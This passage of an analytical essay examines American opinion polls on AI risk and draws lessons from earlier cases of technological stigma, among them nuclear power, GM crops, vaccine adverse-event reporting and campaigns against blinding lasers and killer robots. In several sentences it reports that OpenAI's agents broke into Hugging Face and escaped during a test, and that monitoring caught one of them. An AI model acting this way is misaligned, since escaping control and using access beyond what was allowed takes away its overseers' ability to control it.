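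Two polls show signs of rising concern. The 39% who saw a negative impact in September was up from 36% in August and was the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4, and the increase could be chance. An Economist/YouGov survey from 18–21 September was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). That may be compatible with the flat figures in the table, because someone who was already worried can become more worried without changing her answer to a yes-or-no question.

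The totals may have stayed flat mainly because most people were already worried. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, which left few people to persuade. The breaches may also have kept concern from falling over the summer. The polls can't rule this out, but they are evidence against the claim that a dramatic failure turned the public against AI.

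Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the breaches. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Candidates in the November midterm elections were also arguing about data centres.

Worry hadn't stopped people from using AI either. Between April 2025 and March 2026, when expectations of harm rose so much, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%. Employers and schools may have encouraged some of this. Still, these figures offer little support for the idea that bad publicity reduces the use of AI.

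### What people want done

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and follow rules, but few want them to stop for good. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted development slowed, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, explains why few people want to stop altogether. Most thought the United States had to compete with China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

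People also wanted these things before the breaches. Voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey preferred slower development in 2024. Quinnipiac found that 69% of respondents in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026 thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the ABC poll in October, about two-thirds said the same of the federal government. The polls differ in wording and methods, but they show no sign of a jump in support for regulation.

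The breaches did not make loss of control the public's main concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the larger group could reasonably want stricter limits on who may use powerful models, but those limits would not stop a company's own agents from escaping during a test.

The public's most tangible demand, that AI data centres not be built nearby, has little to do with failures of AI products. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. By October, 72% of respondents in the ABC poll opposed one nearby. A campaign against data centres might slow AI development, which some people who fear catastrophe would welcome, but cheaper power and quieter cooling could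 satisfy its supporters.

### Will concern about AI follow party lines?

In the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its early users, warns that opinion on AI could split in the same way. It attributes the climate split to people's tendency to accept arguments that agree with the views of those around them. The essay describes AI scares as a welcome opportunity to change people's minds, but argues that advocates could waste it by sounding overconfident or contemptuous.

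Attention alone doesn't have to divide people in this way. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that American news coverage of climate change was full of messages from Democratic politicians, and argues that Republican voters reacted against them. On this account, the messenger's party did more to divide people than the amount of coverage did. If the same is true of AI, a failure publicised by engineers or victims would divide the public less than the same failure publicised by one party's candidates.

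The partisan gap in American opinion on AI has changed since 2023. In that year's Reuters/Ipsos survey, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. By 2025, the two parties were equally concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In 2026, the size of the gap has depended on the question. The July figures below come from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026).

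| Published or conducted in 2026 | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| May–June (YouGov) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| July (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| September (YouGov) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
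| October (Associated Press-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
| October (The Pulse of NH) | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |

The parties differ much more in how strongly they feel about AI risk than in whether they see any. The gap was one point on Wisconsin's question, which included people who thought AI only somewhat risky. On the questions about strong concern, it was 21 points in March and 24 in September, so the gap in strong concern existed before the breaches and has probably changed little since.

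The answers about pace are more worrying for advocates. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 5 points in the late spring and about 25 in October. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two polls, while the Republican figure was about 16 points lower in October. If the parties are moving apart, that would resemble the history of climate opinion, and the national average could stay the same if independents moved in the opposite direction to Republicans. But the polls came from two pollsters who worded the question differently, so the comparison won't be reliable until the same question is repeated.

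Trump is a plausible cause of any Republican shift. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. This shows that Republicans' opinions on AI now partly reflect their opinions of Trump, though his firmest supporters would probably approve of his handling of almost any issue.

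Opinion on AI has not yet split by party as it did on climate change. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation of AI, and CBS News found in September that people's views did not closely follow their party. Both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, have called for federal action. Republicans would have a partisan reason to dismiss the next breach if they heard about it mainly in Democratic campaign advertisements, but not if they heard about it from Bannon. In April Americans were about equally likely to trust either party on AI, but by October Democrats led by 26% to 19%, which gives their candidates a reason to run more of those advertisements.

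## How does a technology come to be stigmatised, and what has that cost?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet many of them use it. When a technology is stigmatised, people go further and refuse to buy it, live near it or let anyone build it. In *Technological Stigma* (1995), Gregory, Flynn and Slovic argued that stigma involves both a belief that something is dangerous and a feeling that something good or natural has been tainted, as when oil covers a clean beach. A hazard is most likely to cause this feeling when people dread it and did not choose it, when it falls on some groups more than others, and when its harm has no obvious limit. People also come to doubt that whoever manages the hazard is competent or honest.

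Kunreuther and Slovic point out that stigma can be good for society, for example when people shun a product that really is worse than the alternatives. It does harm when they turn to something more dangerous. Estimating the harm a stigma has done therefore requires finding out what people did instead.

### How an event becomes a signal

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why an event that experts consider minor can cause a large public reaction. Most people learn about a hazard from others. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each select part of what they have heard, interpret it and pass it on, and every step can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People may then avoid a product or demand a law, which can hurt businesses that had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons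 of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

According to Kasperson and colleagues, a story is more likely to alarm people if it gets a lot of coverage, if experts disagree in public, if the details are dramatic, or if the words call up frightening images. For example, during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, reports said that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. Retelling can add to the alarm. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as they passed it on.

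Public concern also depends on what an event seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its "signal value". A train wreck may kill many people without causing much wider concern, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that the experts don't understand the technology or can't control it. An official who resigns on grounds of conscience also sends a strong signal, because people may conclude that the managers are hiding something.

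The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had most of these features. The technology was unfamiliar, its makers had lost control of it, and the story was dramatic. Two months later, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the dangers of AI. Yet most measures of American opinion barely moved. This doesn't refute the theory, because Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict how the public would react. But the small change in opinion is a reason not to assume that a frightening AI failure will produce a stigma.

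People can also underreact. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that attracted little public interest. They reject the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public has a distorted version, because a public reaction has real consequences, including for physical safety. For example, after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

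### Three Mile Island and the body it produced

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Kasperson and colleagues thought nobody was likely to die from what escaped, but that few accidents in American history had been so costly to society. The effects they listed included stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

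Many people had feared nuclear technology long before the accident. In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) traced this fear to images that had existed since the discovery of radioactivity. Nuclear weapons then made those images real, and the government's mishandling of military waste added distrust. The accident therefore strengthened an existing stigma. Another industry might have recovered much faster from an accident with the same number of casualties.

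Three Mile Island also led to the kind of safety improvement advocates hope for. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they realised what was wrong in time. Nobody made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania learned of the incident, much as nobody told TWA's pilots about United's near miss at Dulles. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to spread such warnings.

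INPO also sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant, usually about every two years, and gives the plant a score. It keeps the scores from the public but shows them to the heads of the other utilities, so a badly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of his peers. The utilities' shared insurer also uses the scores in setting premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company knew that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. This industry-wide stigma gave even careful companies a reason to help careless ones.

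American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, as did stricter government rules and the sale of many plants to more specialised operators. INPO could also be slow to get results. It had complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when a regulator could step in if it failed.

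### Did fear or cost stop new reactors?

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States fell sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending the industry's growth. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. They finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected after the 1973 oil crisis, and loans had become expensive. Reactors had also become more expensive to build. Even among those finished before the accident, construction costs more than doubled between reactors begun in the late 1960s and those begun a few years later.

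The accident made the problem worse. New safety rules required changes to half-built plants, which delayed them while interest accumulated. If a utility had borrowed $1 billion at 12% a year, a three-year delay would have added about $400 million in interest, on top of any extra concrete or labour. Public fear contributed to the rules, so it was responsible for part of this cost. But some of the rules corrected faults that the accident had revealed, and that expense should not be counted as a cost of stigma.

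Fear clearly caused some nuclear plants to close. On Long Island, a utility completed the Shoreham reactor for more than $5 billion, but the county refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the reactor, which had never sold power commercially. But the other reactor at Three Mile Island, which the accident hadn't damaged, restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money, largely due to cheap natural gas. The owner later agreed to restart the reactor to supply Microsoft with power.

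More recent experience also suggests that cost is the larger obstacle in the United States. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 61% of Americans favoured nuclear power. Yet few companies have wanted to repeat the experience of two new reactors in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. If stigma had been the main obstacle, construction should have recovered more as opinion improved. Rising costs probably did more than stigma to stop new orders, while stigma added to those costs and made some existing projects impossible to finish.

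Researchers have also disagreed about how much nuclear stigma harms local economies. Metz doubted that a nuclear waste store would cause large losses in the surrounding region. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, replied that his paper contained factual errors and misrepresented the research. Both sides had to argue partly from surveys and comparisons with other places, because the United States had no store for high-level civilian waste. Interested parties sometimes funded this research. An office of the state of Nevada, which was fighting a plan to put the waste there, helped to fund the 1988 paper on social amplification.

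### Deaths after Fukushima

The evidence is better on the cost of closing existing reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes as well as before. They used monthly figures from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating. Electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others, mainly because some had relied more on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, the price rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which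 had got 28% of its electricity from reactors, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had got 3%.

The researchers first found that households used less electricity after prices rose, especially in winter. They then compared deaths in months with similar temperatures but different electricity prices, and found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. The government regulated prices, and companies had to justify any increase by their own costs, so a change in household demand is unlikely to have caused both the price rise and the deaths.

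Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up in proportion gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, the paper cites a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people.

The comparison is somewhat too favourable to nuclear power. Fukushima prefecture has also counted more than 2,300 deaths from the hardship that followed the disaster, many of them among people who had to leave the area around the plant. The national figure assumes that people in small towns responded to prices as people in big cities did. High world oil prices also explain part of the increase in electricity prices, although they would have affected Japan less if its reactors had been running. Even so, the shutdown probably killed more people than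 radiation will, and the estimate leaves out anyone who died from breathing smoke from the extra fuel burned.

Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the accident in Japan, and the main cost was air pollution. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used a machine-learning model trained on hourly power plant records to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that Germany replaced the lost power mostly with coal and imports, and it estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. World Nuclear News reported the study's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

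In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which is a reason to treat the earlier figure for deaths with caution too. They still concluded that the phase-out cost more than it was worth unless policymakers greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

Stigma does not account for all of these deaths. After three meltdowns, Japan had good reason to inspect its other reactors and improve their defences against tsunamis, and a government with no concern for public opinion would also have closed some of them for a time. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Its government weakened the law in 2010 and reversed that decision after Fukushima, but many of the reactors would have closed eventually anyway. The harm in both countries also depended on what replaced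 nuclear power. If Germany had closed its coal plants first, the same public fear of reactors would have led to far fewer deaths.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Some European shoppers bought genetically modified (GM) food willingly at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and they sold well. That year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, which ministers had insisted was safe. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later found the experiments too flawed to support his claim. By then newspapers were warning of "Frankenstein foods", and in 1999 the supermarkets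 removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, including the purée.

European Union governments approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. They had passed no law banning approvals, so people called the pause a "de facto moratorium". The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

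The harm is harder to estimate than in the nuclear cases. The American government said the moratorium had cost its maize farmers about $300 million a year in lost exports, but it was a party to the dispute. When Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014, they found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and reduced pesticide use by 37%. European farmers would probably have gained less, because the benefits were largest in poorer countries with more insect damage. Nobody has shown that Europeans died for lack of GM food, and ordinary maize was a safe replacement.

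Consumers also had sensible reasons to refuse GM food. Most early GM crops made farming easier and earned money for seed companies, but the food was no tastier or healthier and rarely cheaper, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a tiny risk. Some people also objected to giving a few companies control over seeds, a concern that no safety test could address. But the purée was cheaper, and it disappeared anyway. Stigma probably played a part too, by making supermarkets unwilling to stock even a product their customers had been happy to buy.

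### What happens when people read the raw reports

A vaccine experiment is the closest parallel to showing people an AI incident database. The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination. Anyone can submit or read a report, but a report doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness, because when millions of people are vaccinated, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence.

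Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues hoped that openness about these reports would reassure people, and tested this in *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance and trust?* (2016). They randomly divided 1,259 adults into three groups and gave everyone the standard government leaflet on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The second group also learned how VAERS works and saw a summary for 2013, when there were about 10 million vaccinations and reports of 24 people becoming disabled and 7 dying. The third group saw all of this and also read the individual reports of those 31 cases.

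| What people read | Would give the vaccine to a 12-year-old |
|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 73% |
| Leaflet and summary | 78% |
| Leaflet, summary and individual reports | 61% |

The summary slightly increased people's trust in the government's vaccine agency, while the individual reports reduced it. Yet most people who read the reports thought the vaccine had caused few or none of the seven deaths. The most common answer was none, given by about 40%, and only 2% thought it had caused all of them. Scherer and colleagues suggest that vivid stories may put people off the vaccine even when they don't believe it was responsible, or that the medical jargon made them less sure of their decision.

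An editor of an AI incident database might hope to prevent this by showing how often people use AI safely, or by calling every entry an allegation. The experiment suggests that these steps may not be enough, because the third group had also seen the reassuring summary. But the experiment measured only what people said immediately afterwards. Few visitors to a real database would read 31 cases in a row, and a parent's decision would also depend on her doctor and her friends.

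Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that publicity and reports of harm can increase each other. Faasse, Porsius and colleagues, in *Bad news*, compared monthly news coverage and Google searches about an HPV vaccine in New Zealand with the number of adverse events people reported. According to BioTechniques' *How the media influences vaccine behavior*, both the coverage and the searches influenced how many events people reported. More reports can then give journalists more to write about, even if the vaccine is no more dangerous than before.

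Governments can strengthen this cycle, because pausing a product to reassure people may instead convince them that they were right to worry. Japan stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine in June 2013, after news reports of girls with chronic pain and other symptoms. Vaccination rates among eligible girls fell from about 70% to below 1%. *Survey to Document the Adverse Reactions After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* calls the suspension a key moment in a sharp decline in public trust.

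People who know more about a subject may be less easily put off by reports of harm. In *Acceptability of HPV Vaccination for Daughters*, a survey at a Japanese university hospital, the people who knew most about the vaccine were just as willing to accept it whether or not they had heard of adverse events. Among those who knew less, people who had heard of such events tended to be less willing. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the attitude came first. If knowledge does protect people, engineers and regulators may be less likely than the general public to overreact to an incident database.

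A database that only specialists read can also gain a new audience. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Improving Public Understanding of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the public paid little attention to VAERS before the COVID-19 pandemic. When VAERS was more than 30 years old, the center urged the government to give it a clearer name, such as "Vaccination Safety Monitor", so that people would be less likely to misread its contents.

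### How far AI resembles these cases

The comparison with vaccines is weakest on cause. A death after vaccination is usually a coincidence, but when a driverless bus hits a wall, the bus is clearly involved. Distrust caused by AI incident reports may therefore be more justified. Scherer and colleagues could also treat a fall in willingness to vaccinate as a bad result, because the HPV vaccine prevents cancer at very little risk. A fall in willingness to use AI is not good or bad in general. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for medical advice may be better or worse off, depending on whether they then see a doctor.

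AI is also harder to stigmatise as a whole because it includes so many products. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, quote a panel of experts who warned against regulating AI in general because "it isn't any one thing". People might find it hard to avoid AI in general for the same reason. A parent could refuse to let her child talk to a companion chatbot and still use AI to translate a letter, often without thinking of it as AI. Users also notice the benefits directly, unlike the shoppers who saw no advantage in GM maize. In this respect AI is more like cars, which people kept buying after Nader's book. A stigma seems more likely to attach to one kind of AI, such as companion chatbots or autonomous agents.

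Even a strong public stigma might do less to stop AI than it did to stop nuclear reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists differences that critics of the comparison have pointed out, including that AI is digital and hard to detect. A government can easily see whether a reactor is running, and a town can refuse to have one. But an AI company that loses its public customers could keep developing a model for its own use, or sell it to businesses whose customers never learn that those businesses use it.

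AI companies might nevertheless create something like INPO, because they share a reputation as nuclear operators do. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out for an industry-wide problem suggests that at least one company sees the problem as shared. But AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could tell one another about their mistakes without losing business. AI companies would also need a common insurer, or a regulator with the power to close a badly run laboratory, because otherwise the worst performer could ignore the others.

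The nuclear estimates are also possible only because researchers can measure both sides of the comparison in the same terms. They know roughly how many people die from coal smoke or cold homes, and they have records of past nuclear accidents. Nobody has comparable figures for the benefits people would lose by avoiding AI, and experts disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million would expect an AI stigma to cause large losses for little gain, like the shutdown after Fukushima, while someone who puts it at one in ten could think the stigma worthwhile even if the losses were far greater than Germany's.

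## Can a technology usefully be stigmatised in advance?

Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe might want to stigmatise it before one happens. In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote an essay on how moral disgust could delay general AI, a system able to do most of what people can do. He predicted a backlash without judging whether it would be good. In later discussion he leaned towards encouraging one, because he thought it would probably work faster than regulation.

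### How a backlash could slow AI

Miller started from the fear of artificial minds that people had already learned from stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. A failure would only have to connect that fear with a real product. He expected the failures to come from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He thought the most likely triggers were job losses, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence, such as terrorists sending out drones that recognise faces. Journalists would cover these cases because outrage attracts readers, and the public would come to see AI research as evil rather than merely risky.

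Miller expected the stigma to spread from there to everyone the industry depends on. Engineers used to high status would move to computer games or cybersecurity, which pay well and carry no stigma. Investors would avoid AI as many avoid tobacco. Cloud-computing firms, banks and even landlords would turn the industry away for fear of sharing its reputation. Politicians could then pass previously impossible laws, and people who thought AI research was evil would report anyone who broke them. A few million committed people might be enough, since they would far outnumber those who work in AI. Miller wanted the movement to stay peaceful, partly because it would lose its moral advantage if it turned violent.

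The stigma against poison gas, one of his examples, took hold after the harm. Many governments had promised in 1899 not to fire shells designed to spread poisonous gas, but in April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and both sides used gas for the rest of the war. The more durable treaty against using it dates from 1925, when many veterans in Europe were living with gas injuries.

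Human cloning supports Miller's argument better. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of babies, and nobody has convincingly shown that they have cloned one. But few people wanted a cloned baby, and the bans left researchers free to clone animals and, in some countries, human cells.

Miller also thinks that hostility from the political left badly slowed research on intelligence and the genetics of behaviour, fields close to his own. The stigma surely kept some researchers away, but it did not stop large and expensive studies. In 2018 geneticists published an analysis of schooling that used DNA from 1.1 million people.

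### Who would stop, and who would carry on?

Critics of Miller's argument doubt that people could shun AI as a whole. One pointed out that "doing AI" is much vaguer than working with human stem cells. The computers it needs also serve the rest of the economy, and a company that improves the technology slightly can profit at once. Miller replied that the great benefits of general AI are speculative, and that other fields had also promised great benefits until stigma made the public stop believing in them. This is a fair reply about benefits nobody has seen yet, but it is weaker about those people get every day, and Miller accepts that narrow AI has clear benefits.

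The kind of backlash he describes would threaten those benefits first, because the failures would come from narrow AI. Someone disgusted by deepfake pornography has a reason to support a law against it, but no particular reason to object to a laboratory's unreleased research model. Another critic predicted that the backlash would therefore miss the most dangerous systems.

Careful developers might also leave first. Suppose 1,000 people work on advanced AI and 300 of them are unusually careful about safety. If a stigma drives out half of the careful ones and a tenth of the others, 780 people remain, of whom 150 are careful. The workforce has shrunk by 22%, but the careful share has fallen from 30% to 19%. Progress would probably slow down, but a less careful group would be building each new system. Miller observes that the people who stay in stigmatised fields tend to be disagreeable and thick-skinned.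 He meant this as a reason to think that AI researchers, who aren't used to being hated, would quit, but it also suggests that those who stayed would tend to have these traits.

Miller doubts that careful insiders achieve much. He thinks charities that supported AI companies in the hope of steering them underestimated the influence of money and pride. If he is right, little is lost when careful people leave these companies. But OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent that allegedly escaped in September 2026, and somebody who cared about safety presumably built that monitoring.

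Stigma may also backfire if it comes before most people agree with it. One reader of Miller's argument compared AI researchers with people who eat meat. Calling meat-eaters evil may push them to stop if most people around them are already vegetarian. But if almost everyone eats meat, the accusation forces bystanders to decide whether the meat-eater or the accuser is the bad person, and both lose respect. That loss hurts a small movement, which still needs to win people over. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't know that they are the majority. On this view, advocates mainly need to make the agreement public so that people feel safe acting on it.

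The polls support only part of this reply. Most Americans are worried about AI, but people can be worried without wanting it stopped for good or thinking that its engineers are wicked. The same reader noted that the public looks to leading AI scientists, and even to the heads of AI companies, when judging whether the danger is real. Advocates who stigmatised these people would discredit some of those best placed to convince the public of the danger.

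### Lasers that blind

Weapons offer a better test than opinion polls, because campaigners have twice tried to get governments to reject a new weapon before armies adopted it widely. They succeeded with lasers designed to blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) led that effort, and Doswald-Beck, one of its lawyers, describes it in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

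In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring blinding laser weapons illegal. Most governments took them for science fiction and showed little interest. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. The experts documented how suddenly the lasers would blind people and how severe the resulting depression would be. In 1994 the Red Cross put its case in an eight-page brochure. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, whom people could picture more easily than victims of a laser.

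Two products then ended the indifference. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, and a leaflet advertised its power to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In January the United States had been the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any new treaty. Human Rights Watch reported that US military lawyers considered intentional blinding lawful. In May Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress signed a letter supporting a ban. On 1 September the Defense Department changed its policy. Governments adopted the treaty on 13 October, and the US Army cancelled its laser.

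The treaty restricts armies very little. As the ICRC summarises it, the ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. Soldiers may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and blinding someone by accident while doing so doesn't break the rule. Countries may not transfer the banned weapons, but the treaty doesn't forbid making them, because several governments objected that a production ban would require inspections. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out the oddity that international law permits a laser that burns a person to death.

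Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that this narrowness is a large part of why the ban succeeded. Armies knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could often get the same result by dazzling the enemy temporarily. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to agree, since their enemies would soon have had blinding lasers too. The Red Cross expected one to cost no more than a rifle.

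Crootof writes that no state has ever used blinding lasers in war, but there may have been one case before the ban. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the Red Cross's belief that such a weapon had blinded an American soldier in the Gulf War of 1991. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggests that, since the ban, stigma has helped to restrain even countries that never joined the treaty. It may have, but armies also hardly needed these weapons and could easily do without them. The campaign for the ban worked mainly through officials, doctors and legislators. Landmines were far more prominent at the time, and the mass disgust that Miller has in mind played only a small part.

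### Robots that kill

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"* (2013) reported that the campaign wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on fully autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The campaigners took the treaty on blinding lasers as their model. They admitted that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that those lasers could not, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that it also made states less willing to agree to one.

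The campaign's main argument, that a machine can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, also had a weakness. A version of it had worked against landmines, but software might learn to make the distinction, which a landmine never will. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer warn that the argument makes autonomous weapons acceptable as soon as people believe they can tell soldiers from civilians. They would rather appeal to human dignity, since people can object to a machine deciding whom to kill however accurate it is. Advocates who publicise faulty AI products face the same difficulty. If people shun a chatbot because it gives bad advice about self-harm, they will have less reason to shun it as the advice improves.

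The pair also compared the campaign with earlier ones against lasers and landmines. Those weapons were easy to recognise, and campaigners could describe or photograph the blindness and lost limbs they typically caused. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on for part of a mission, and an autonomous drone may look just like one with a remote pilot. Some air-defence systems have fired without a human decision for decades, so it is hard even to say which weapons a ban would cover. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists, but it made the problem sound futuristic, and governments that opposed a ban could call the discussion premature.

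That excuse has become harder to use. Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'*, on a December 2021 conference, mentions a UN panel's finding that the first autonomous drone attack may already have happened in Libya.

The UN talks on killer robots belong to the same convention as the laser treaty, and any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Members agreed to work on an accord for two more years but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will recommend whether the accord should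 be binding.

The campaign has nevertheless persuaded many governments. In 2020 about 30 members of the convention supported a ban. At the latest conference nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier. But the campaign has not won over the countries that would have to give up the most. Rosert and Sauer's criticisms are persuasive, but the military value of these weapons could explain the deadlock on its own, so a better slogan might not have won those countries over either.

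Campaigners could take the issue elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did when they gave up on the same convention. In 1997 they won a separate treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Landmines then became so disreputable that many countries outside the treaty also stopped using or selling them. But the stigma has depended partly on how safe countries feel. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

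### Biologists who paused their own work

In the 1970s biologists warned early about recombinant DNA technology, which joins genes from different organisms, but they did not try to stigmatise it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and the bacteria belonged to a species that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

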